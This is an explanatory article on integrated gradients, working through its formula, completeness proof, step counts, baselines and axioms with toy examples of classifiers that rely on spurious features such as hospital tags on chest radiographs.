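# Integrated gradients and the diagnosis of reliance on spurious features

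## Why can a classifier pass its tests for the wrong reason?

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining single predictions of a neural network. It divides the network's output among the input features, giving each pixel of an image or each word of a sentence a number for its share. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and presented it partly as a debugging tool. A network can answer correctly on every test its developers run while relying on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray image. Developers can't detect this from test scores alone, and researchers have since used integrated gradients to look for it.

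### Classifiers and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of input features, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, and returns a score for each possible class. If the input is a radiograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the features are 50,176 brightness values, and the score $F(x)$ might be the probability that the patient has pneumonia. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no.

In a neural network, this function is a long chain of simple operations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the scores match the labels of the training examples as closely as possible on average. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it is hard to read off the weights because there are so many of them. The pneumonia network examined in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and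 colleagues, 2018) had 6,963,081.

The gradient describes how the function behaves near one input. If feature $x_i$ changes slightly and all the others stay where they are, the change in the score per unit of change in the feature is the partial derivative $\partial F / \partial x_i$, and the gradient is the list of all $n$ of these. Suppose a toy model has two features, the cloudiness of the lungs and the brightness of a tag, both between 0 and 1, and that

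$$F = 0.2 \cdot \text{lungs} + 0.7 \cdot \text{tag}.$$

The gradient is (0.2, 0.7). Brightening the tag by 0.1 raises the score by 0.07, and clouding the lungs by 0.1 raises it by 0.02. In a linear model like this one the gradient is simply the list of coefficients, the same for every image. Sundararajan and colleagues treat the gradient as the natural counterpart of those coefficients in a deep network, though there it varies from one input to the next, so its value at a single image is a poor guide to what larger changes would do. (Integrated gradients gets around this by adding up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.)

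### The same score from two different rules

Developers usually judge a classifier on a held-out test set, which is a random sample of the available data that they keep out of training. The test examples therefore come from the same source as the training examples. This check catches a network that has merely memorised its training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes it as, in effect, a guarantee about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The check measures how often the network's answers are right, but it doesn't identify which features produced them.

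A small count makes the gap visible. Take a test set of 200 radiographs, 100 from patients with pneumonia and 100 from patients without. A hospital tag appears on 95 of the positive images and on 5 of the negative ones. One rule ignores the lungs and predicts pneumonia whenever the tag is there. It gets 95 positives and 95 negatives right, 190 out of 200. Another rule uses only the lungs and makes five mistakes in each class, so it also gets 190 right. Now move both rules to a hospital that tags patients without regard to their illness, or to one that has no tags at all:

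| Where the tag appears | Tag rule | Lung rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 positives, 5 of 100 negatives | 95% | 95% |
| 50 of 100 positives, 50 of 100 negatives | 50% | 95% |
| nowhere | 50% | 95% |

Sorting the test images by tag and illness would distinguish the two rules, whereas a larger test set from the first hospital would only show more precisely that both score 95%. The tag rule fails on all ten images that have only the tag or only the illness (five tagged negatives and five untagged positives), while the lung rule should get nine or ten of them right if its mistakes are unrelated to the tag. But someone has to suspect the tag before sorting by it. And if the tag had appeared on all 100 positives and no negatives, those ten images would not exist, and no analysis of scores on that test set could separate a perfect tag rule from a perfect lung rule.

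Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a tiny network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three features could therefore separate the classes: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between location and class, because it had learned to classify by location.

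Training minimises the average error, regardless of which feature reduces it, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tag or the corner even when the lungs or the shape would do as well. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that training favours an irrelevant feature when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn. Sometimes the irrelevant feature is also the better predictor. If the lungs in the count above were hard to interpret and the best lung rule scored only 80%, the tag rule would score 15 points higher on the held-out images, and a developer who picked the model with the higher score would wrongly pick the one that relies on the tag.

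D'Amour and colleagues separate two situations in which a classifier relies on a shortcut. In the first, a sound model with an equally good held-out score exists, but the training procedure has no reason to select it. They found that training runs identical except for the random seed could end in models with different shortcuts. In the second, the shortcut carries information missing from the rest of the input, so any model with the best possible held-out score has to use it. For example, dermatologists' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions may carry a doctor's judgement that the picture itself lacks.

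### Three hospitals

Zech and colleagues pooled chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, with radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A model that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861, because Mount Sinai supplied more than nine in ten of the positive cases.

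Their network scored 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined. It scored 0.805 and 0.733 on images from each hospital separately, where the hospital gives no clue because it is the same for every patient, and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is suggestive but not clean. The Indiana set held only 39 positive cases, and the sites differed in their patients and in how readily they assigned the label. A second experiment from the same study is more convincing. Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases fell between the hospitals. With 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. So the test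 score went *up* by 16 points as the network became no better, and probably worse, at a hospital it had not trained on. (The Indiana figures have wide error bars, so the fall is less certain than the rise.)

A separate network identified the source of NIH and Mount Sinai images more than 99.9% of the time. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image was a strong clue. But in a sample of NIH images, almost three quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify the source, so covering the token would probably not have fixed the problem.

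### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A *core feature* is one that the task itself connects to the label, such as clouded lung tissue for pneumonia. A *spurious feature* correlates with the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar definition and gives the example of a hospital tag on a hand radiograph, which has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that uses a spurious feature.

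The vocabulary is not fully settled. Some authors call the feature a "shortcut", and others speak of confounders or of Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt that tries to organize these terms, calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Such correlations can come from the world, as with waterbirds, which appear near water more often than landbirds, or from data collection, as when only the waterbird pictures bear a photographer's signature. The survey's documented cases include a model of product quality in sheet metal manufacturing that gave more weight to production speed than to the forces on the metal, and a set of image classifiers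 that relied on photographers' tags.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, so the model and the data aren't enough to determine it. In the survey's bird example, the background is spurious if the aim is to recognise the kind of bird. If the aim is to sort the pictures by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's features are spurious. The pictures and the network could be the same in both cases. Adebayo and colleagues therefore rely on domain expertise to identify spurious features. A radiologist knows that a metal token has nothing to do with pneumonia, but one could not compute that from anything inside the network.

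Spuriousness is hard to define by statistics alone. Ye and colleagues require that a spurious attribute be non-predictive of the label and appear in more than one class. The Darmstadt survey objects that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. This seems right, since a tag that appeared on every positive image and no negative one would predict the label perfectly without being part of what the label describes. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that, in practice, researchers often judge a correlation by its effects, such as whether it helps or hinders the task or fits broader goals, instead of applying a formal definition.

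A model doesn't always learn a shortcut from a spurious feature in its data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes an experiment with five spurious correlations planted in sound recordings. The classifiers turned four of them into shortcuts but not the fifth. Diagnosing a model therefore requires measuring its *reliance* on a feature, which is how much its output changes when that feature changes and the rest stay fixed.

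In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on Waterbirds, a standard collection of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird had its usual background. They then tested the network on the same birds with both backgrounds. It correctly classified 91% of waterbirds over water but 46% over land, and 99% of landbirds over land but 78% over water. When they trained it with no correlation between bird and background, swapping the background changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

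Reliance on a spurious feature is therefore a matter of degree. The network must have learned something about birds, or it would have failed on nearly every waterbird over land. An ordinary held-out test would still hide most of the problem, because waterbirds over land made up only about 1% of the training images. Weighting the four accuracies by each group's share of the training data gives about 96% correct overall.

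### What attribution offers, and two ways to be wrong

Swapping a background works well when someone already suspects the background, but attribution can be computed without suspecting any particular feature. An *attribution* gives each input feature a number for its share in one prediction of a model, usually relative to some reference input. In the toy model, with lungs at 0.5 and the tag at 1, the score is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Relative to a blank image with both features at 0, the lungs contribute 0.1 and the tag 0.7, so seven eighths of the score comes from the tag. Someone still has to look at the result and recognise what the tag is.

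The division is obvious for a linear model but not for a network with millions of weights. Different methods give different answers for such a network, so the attribution itself may be mistaken. It is easy to confuse whether an attribution is true to the model with whether the model is right about the world. If a pneumonia network depends on the tag, an attribution map that highlights the tag is a correct account of a bad model. A map that highlights the lungs would be false, even though a radiologist would be pleased to see it. If the network depends only on the lungs, a map that highlights the tag could mislead a developer into throwing away a good model.

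These cases are hard to tell apart from the attribution map alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical evaluation they could think of mixed together the errors of the model, the errors of the attribution method and the side effects of altering the input. Knowing the right answer to the task doesn't help much either. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a model can reach 100% accuracy on a dataset without learning the true labelling rule, so an attribution that departs from that rule may still describe the model correctly. The paper's solution is to design the network as well as the data, so that the experimenter knows which features the network uses.

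A related dispute concerns Shapley values, a method from game theory that also divides a prediction among input features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right variant depends on whether the user wants to be faithful to the model or to the data, with credit risk and biological discovery as contrasting cases. Applied work often mistakes claims about the model for claims about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) documents this in business research, where researchers report how a model's prediction varies with a feature as if the real outcome varied the same way. In the pneumonia example, the mistake would be to conclude that the tag has something to do with pneumonia because it raises the network's score. No radiologist would accept that, but a reader might accept a similar claim about a less familiar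 feature.

Attribution also differs from reliance, though both concern only the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, distinguishes between dividing a single prediction into contributions and measuring how the prediction would change if a feature were altered externally, and warns that people who conflate the two misread their models. Here, reliance means the effect of such a change. A developer who has the network can usually check it by altering the feature and running the network again, but has to ask a radiologist whether the feature should matter.

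## How does integrated gradients divide a prediction among the input features?

In the toy model of lungs and tag, each feature's share was its coefficient times its value. The obvious counterpart in a deep network is the gradient at the given image times the value. But a network's output can level off once the evidence for a class is strong, which researchers call *saturation*. Small changes to the input then barely move the score, so the gradient is close to zero even for the features that produced the score.

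Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the failure with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. So $f$ rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. Moving from a *baseline* of 0, a reference input meant to carry no signal, to the input $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, and only $x$ can have caused the rise. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so gradient times value gives $x$ an attribution of 0. Similarly, a map of a pneumonia network could leave out the hospital tag because the tag had raised the score to its maximum.

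But the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from the baseline to the input, and integrated gradients (IG) uses the gradient there.

### The formula

For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a feature $i$, the attribution is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a blend of baseline and input that moves along a straight line from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the input at $\alpha = 1$. If the baseline is a black image, the blends are the input image at increasing brightness. The partial derivative measures how sensitive the score is to feature $i$ at one of these blends. Since the interval from 0 to 1 has length 1, the integral is the average of that sensitivity along the line.

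The factor in front, $x_i - x_i'$, is the change in the feature's value from the baseline to the input. A feature with the same value in both therefore gets an attribution of zero, however the network uses it. This is one reason the choice of baseline matters. In the one-input example, the change is 2 and the average gradient is 1/2, so $x$ gets an attribution of 1, which is the entire rise in the output.

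### Why the attributions add up

Integrated gradients has a property called *completeness*: the attributions of all features add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof is short. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score at each point of the line. When $\alpha$ grows by a tiny amount, every feature moves at its own speed $x_i - x_i'$, and the chain rule adds up the effects of these movements on the score:

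$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, (x_i - x_i').$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate of change from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the score between the baseline and the input. The right-hand side is a finite sum, so each term can be integrated separately, and the integral of the $i$-th term is exactly the formula for $\text{IG}_i$. Therefore

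$$\text{IG}_1(x) + \cdots + \text{IG}_n(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The proof needs a continuous $F$ whose derivatives exist at almost every point of the line. ReLU has no derivative at its kink, but a line normally crosses such kinks at isolated points, which add nothing to an integral. However, if a developer attributed the final yes or no instead of the score, $F$ would jump at the threshold and have zero gradient on both sides. Every attribution would then be zero, leaving the change from no to yes unexplained.

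Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, and other paths between the same two points can split the same sum differently. The sum equals the input's score minus the baseline's, so if the image scores 0.9 and the baseline 0.3, the attributions add up to 0.6. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline scores near zero, in which case the attributions add up to approximately the image's score.

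### An example with two features

Let $c$ be a core feature, such as clouded lungs, and $s$ a spurious one, such as the tag. Suppose the model is

$$F(c, s) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - c - 2s).$$

The score equals $c + 2s$ until that sum reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. It is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1). At the input the sum is 3, well above 1, so the gradient is zero for both features and does not show how much either contributed to the score.

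On the straight line from baseline to input, $c$ and $s$ both equal $\alpha$. The sum $c + 2s$ is then $3\alpha$, which reaches 1 at $\alpha = 1/3$. Up to that point the gradient is (1, 2), and after it (0, 0). Both features travel a distance of 1, so

$$\text{IG}_c = 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + 0 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{IG}_s = 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + 0 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

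The two attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires. The tag gets twice as much as the lungs because, on the part of the line where the score climbs at all, it climbs twice as fast with $s$ as with $c$. (Whether the score would fall without the tag is a separate question, which these two numbers don't settle.)

### Computing the integral

Nobody can solve the integral on paper for a network with millions of weights. Software replaces it with a Riemann sum, an average over finitely many points:

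$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the output $F$ to explain, a baseline $x'$ and a number of steps $m$.
2. Form the $m$ blends $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$ for $k = 1, \ldots, m$.
3. Run the network on each blend and compute the gradient of $F$ with respect to the input.
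4. Average the $m$ gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by $x_i - x_i'$.
6. Add up the attributions and compare the sum with $F(x) - F(x')$. If the two are too far apart, raise $m$ and start again from step 2.

Step 3 uses backpropagation, as in training, but the weights stay fixed and the input varies. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, so the amount of computation depends on the number of steps and the size of the network. For example, 50 steps require 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

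With ten steps, the two-feature model has its gradient sampled at $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three of those points lie before 1/3, so the average gradient is (0.3, 0.6), a little short of the true (1/3, 2/3). More steps bring the estimate closer:

| Steps | $c$ | $s$ | Sum (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
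| 100 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.333 | 0.666 | 0.999 |

With one step, the only sample is the input itself, so the method reduces to gradient times value and has the same failure it was meant to fix. Going from 10 to 20 steps doesn't reduce the error here, because 6 of the 20 points fall before the kink, the same fraction as 3 of 10. But with $m$ steps the error in the sum is at most $3/m$, so it must eventually shrink as steps are added. In real computations, the error tends to fall at the same rate but more smoothly. In *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which tests a variant of the method on 100 synthetic features, the error in the sum roughly halves each time the number of steps doubles.

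The position of the points also matters. If the ten samples start at 0 and end at 0.9, four of them fall before the kink and the sum is 1.2 instead of 0.9. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error of this left-hand sum. In this bound, each interval contributes half its squared width times the rate at which the gradient changes there. Most of the error comes from stretches where the gradient changes quickly, and the paper's algorithm spaces the samples to minimize the bound.

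### How many steps are enough?

Sundararajan and colleagues found in 2017 that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of its target, and recommended that developers check this every time. For a translation system, they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the network was highly nonlinear. The two-feature model would fail the 5% check with 20 steps and pass it with 100.

Current software libraries include both the computation and the check. Captum, a widely used open-source library, uses 50 steps by default, according to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation page. It places them by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which uses unevenly spaced and unequally weighted points and is very accurate for smooth functions. The method loses much of that advantage when the gradient drops suddenly, as it does at 1/3 above. Captum can also return the gap between the summed attributions and the actual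 difference in output, which it calls the "convergence delta". Seldon's *integrated gradients* page lists the same default step count and quadrature rule for the Alibi library.

Whether 50 steps are enough depends on the model and on what the attributions are for. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), 128 steps were enough for AlexNet, an early image network, judged against a run of 300. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which attributes predictions to concepts inside image networks, found that 20 steps ranked the concepts almost exactly as 300 did, with a rank correlation above 0.998. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used integrated gradients to help detect news texts that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. The ranking of the altered words stopped improving after about 25 steps, but the detector kept improving up to 100.

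Large language models seem to need more than the default of 50 steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried between 100 and 1,500 steps and chose 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 steps each for 123 of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 each for the other five. A developer who keeps the default for such a model should at least check the convergence delta.

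A small delta is necessary but doesn't prove that the individual attributions are right. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the delta equals the numerical error of the integral summed over all features. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel. Take the model

$$F(c, s) = \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 + s - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2,$$

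again with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On the line, the gradient is $\alpha$ for $c$ and $1 - \alpha$ for $s$, so each feature should get 1/2. A single step gives $c$ everything and $s$ nothing. The sum is exactly 1 and the check passes, although the spurious feature has vanished from the explanation. The remedy is to run the computation again with many more steps and compare the attributions one by one, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* and *Visual-TCAV* did with their runs of 300.

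### What happens on the flat part of the path

In the two-feature model, the gradient drops to exactly zero once the score levels off, so the flat part of the line contributes nothing. Real networks level off less cleanly. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tracked the output of Inception-v3, an image network, as a picture faded in from grey. In their example, nearly all of the rise came in the first third of the path.

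They then split the integral at the point where the output had completed 90% of its rise. By completeness, the attributions from the flat remainder add up to only 10% of the total. But measured by the overall size of the attributions regardless of sign, the flat part outweighed the steep part by about 2.5 to 1 on Inception-v3, averaged over 2,500 images, and by about 1.7 to 1 on two other networks. Pixels on the flat part had large positive and negative attributions that nearly cancelled.

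Integrated gradients therefore captures the rise that a gradient at the input misses, but it also picks up a lot of noise from the flat region it was meant to avoid. Miglani and colleagues got maps that looked cleaner when they kept only the steep part of the path. These maps also did better in a test that blanks out the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels and compares the effects on the output (0.284 against 0.249 for the full integral on Inception-v3). The test is limited evidence, because nobody knows the true importance of each pixel in such a network. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output along the path before trusting the map. *IG-Lens* (2026), which adapts the method to the layers of language models, goes further and credits each step with the observed change in output, so a step where the output doesn't change gets no credit.

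### Class probability or logit?

The formula needs a single number $F$, and a classifier offers at least two candidates. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, the *logit* $z_c$. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Completeness holds whether integrated gradients is applied to a predicted probability or to an unbounded score, and the attributions add up to the change in whichever output is used.

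One argument for attributing the logit is that softmax flattens the output a second time. The gradient of $y_c$ contains the gradient of the class's own logit multiplied by $y_c(1 - y_c)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. The probability also depends on the logits of all the other classes. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS*, attribute the logit for this reason in a model that uses recordings of blood oxygen in the brain to distinguish schizophrenia from bipolar disorder. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation page for Xplique, another software library, also recommends using the layer before softmax.

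In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue the opposite. Adding the same quantity to every logit changes no probability, but it can completely change the gradients of the logits. Suppose the logit for pneumonia is $c + 5b$ and the logit for no pneumonia is $5b$, where $b$ is the brightness of the scan. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), attributing the pneumonia logit gives 1 to $c$ and 5 to $b$. Attributing the probability gives $c$ the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.73 and gives $b$ nothing, because brightness has no effect on the probability. A developer who looked only at the logit would conclude that the model depends mainly on brightness and might discard the model for no good reason.

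Lerma and Lucas therefore favour probabilities for methods that integrate along a path, since they already collect gradients from before the output saturates. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) raises the related concern that, in a different family of heatmaps, explaining the logit can highlight regions that belong to other classes. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested attribution methods on networks with planted triggers and found that methods based on integration did better when they explained logits.

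The two findings are compatible. Lerma and Lucas show that a logit can mislead, but not how often this happens in trained networks. For a model with two classes, a developer can avoid the dilemma by attributing the difference between the two logits. In the brightness example, the shared term cancels and leaves $c$, with no softmax to flatten the result.

### From single numbers to pixels and words

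A pixel in a colour photograph consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so integrated gradients gives it three attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues combine these into one score per pixel. Adding them is the natural method, because the pixel scores then still sum to the change in output. Attributions can also be added over a whole region, such as everything inside the outline of a hospital tag, or over any other group of features. In one molecule that Sundararajan and colleagues analysed, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%.

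Some software does not sum a pixel's attributions across channels. A medical-imaging toolkit from frankkramer-lab takes the largest value instead, so a pixel with attributions of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2 counts as 0.3, although its net contribution is −0.1. The toolkit also rescales the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. If some pixels are negative, a pixel with no contribution ends up between 0 and 1 and looks moderately important. Such maps can still show where to look, but their values no longer sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline.

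Text needs one more step because words can't vary continuously, as taking a gradient requires. Language models convert each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a list of often hundreds of numbers, and integrated gradients blends the baseline and the input in that form. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes the result as a matrix with one attribution for each embedding dimension of each token. Summing over the dimensions gives a score per token, and summing over the pieces of a word gives a score per word. A translation system also requires a choice of which output to explain, and Sundararajan and colleagues attributed the probability of each output token separately. In a translated greeting, the German "morgen" was attributed mostly to the English "morning".

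Averaging also works if every group has the same size. Wang and colleagues averaged the attributions over the 600 time points in each of 22 measurement channels, keeping their signs. This divides each channel's total by 600 and doesn't change the channels' ranking.

### Negative and zero attributions

A negative attribution means that moving the feature from its baseline value to its actual value lowered the output on balance. With a black baseline, no pixel value can decrease, so the attribution has the same sign as the average gradient. If $F$ is a probability, a feature's attributions across all classes add up to zero, so a negative attribution for one class is offset by positive attributions for others. This need not be true if $F$ is a logit.

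Negative values also make percentages awkward. If one feature contributes 0.9 and another −0.3 to a rise of 0.6, the first accounts for 150% of the rise. The sign at a single pixel can also be misleading about the object it belongs to. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative attributions inside the lesions and positive ones around their edges, which they interpreted as the network focusing on the boundary of a lesion. Whether a lesion raises or lowers the grade depends on the sum over the whole lesion, so the negative values inside it don't show that it lowers the grade.

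A feature can receive an attribution of zero because its opposing effects along the path cancel. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small network that computes $d = a + b - ab$. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, with a baseline of zero for both. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which falls steadily from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, so its average is zero. Integrated gradients therefore assigns zero to $a$ and the entire output of 1 to $b$, although $a$ influences the output at every point on the path except the midpoint.

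## Why this formula and not another?

Many attribution rules satisfy completeness, including one that attributes the entire change in output to the first pixel of every image. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore defended integrated gradients with further axioms, meaning properties that any reasonable attribution method should have, and argued that earlier methods lacked at least one of them.

### Sensitivity

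Sensitivity (a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. For example, if two radiographs are identical apart from the hospital tag, and a network scores them 0.2 and 0.9, the tag's attribution can't be zero. Plain gradients break this axiom because of saturation, as in the one-input network whose output had levelled off at $x = 2$.

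Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, two older ways of drawing heatmaps, break it as well. Both send a signal backwards from the output to the input, as an ordinary gradient computation does, but they block the signal at a ReLU when it is negative. Take the network

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The network's output is 2 at (3, 0) and 1 at (3, 1), so changing $x_2$ alone halves it. But because $x_2$ enters with a minus sign, the signal that arrives at its ReLU is negative, and both methods give $x_2$ an attribution of zero for every input.

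Sensitivity (b), which game theorists call the dummy axiom, requires an attribution of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. If the tag never affects a network's output, the map must not highlight it. The axiom gives weak protection against *false alarms*, attributions that point to a spurious feature on which the model does not rely. It applies only if changing the feature never changes the output for any input, and in a trained image network, almost every pixel probably affects the score a little for some input.

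### Implementation invariance

Two networks that give the same output for every input should receive the same attributions, even if their internal structure differs. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and any difference between the attributions would then be unrelated to the predictions. Gradients satisfy this axiom because they depend only on the function.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do not. These methods pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity on the input with its activity on the baseline, and uses the ratio of the two changes, output over input, in place of the gradient. Such a "discrete gradient" steps over the flat regions that defeat plain gradients. But the result depends on the wiring. Compare the network above with

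$$G(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

If $x_1$ is at least 1, the two formulas agree term by term, and if $x_1$ is below 1, both outputs are 0. So $F$ and $G$ are the same function. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1, and DeepLIFT's basic rule works out as follows:

- In $F$, the quantity inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, a discrete slope of 1/2. The inner ReLUs have slope 1. So $x_1$ gets 3 · 1/2 = 1.5 and $x_2$ gets −0.5.
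- In $G$, the quantity $x_1 - 1$ goes from −1 to 2 while its ReLU goes from 0 to 2, a discrete slope of 2/3. The outer ReLU has slope 1. So $x_1$ gets 3 · 2/3 = 2 and $x_2$ gets −1.

Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, because along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the output stays at 0 until halfway and then has gradient (1, −1). Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives the two networks different attributions.

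The discrepancy arises because discrete gradients do not obey the chain rule. For true gradients, multiplying the slopes layer by layer always yields the slope of the whole function. For $x_1$, the discrete slopes multiply to 1/2 in $F$ and 2/3 in $G$, although the whole function is the same. In a chain with one quantity at each stage, the products would be correct, because the intermediate change cancels:

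$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h} \cdot \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta x} = \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta x}.$$

The 2017 paper states the failure for a chain of this kind, but it doesn't occur there. It arises when two features feed into the same unit. $F$ subtracts its threshold of 1 after combining the features, so both lose half their credit to the flat region. $G$ subtracts the threshold from $x_1$ alone, so only $x_1$ loses credit.

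### Linearity and symmetry

Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. If a hospital averages the scores of two networks, and the tag gets an attribution of 0.6 in one and 0.2 in the other, it must get 0.4 in the average.

Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. The symmetry axiom requires such features to receive equal attributions whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Suppose a network responds only to the total brightness of two tags in opposite corners. If both tags are absent from the baseline and equally bright in the image, they must receive equal attributions. The axiom does not constrain the attributions when one tag is brighter than the other, and this gap later proved important.

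### Paths and the sharing of costs

Integrated gradients satisfies all of these axioms, but so do other methods. A *path method* replaces the straight line with some curve $\gamma(t)$ that runs from the baseline at $t = 0$ to the input at $t = 1$:

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i} \, \gamma_i'(t) \, dt.$$

Here $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the speed at which feature $i$ moves. On the straight line, that speed is the constant $x_i - x_i'$, which gives the formula for integrated gradients.

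The model $F = x_1 x_2$ has a high score only if both features are present. For the baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the attributions are areas in the unit square. With $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, $x_1$ gets the area under the path and $x_2$ gets the area above it. The diagonal gives each feature 1/2. A path that first raises $x_1$ to 1 and then raises $x_2$ has no area under it, so $x_2$ gets the full attribution of 1. Other paths produce every other split, and the two attributions always add up to 1.

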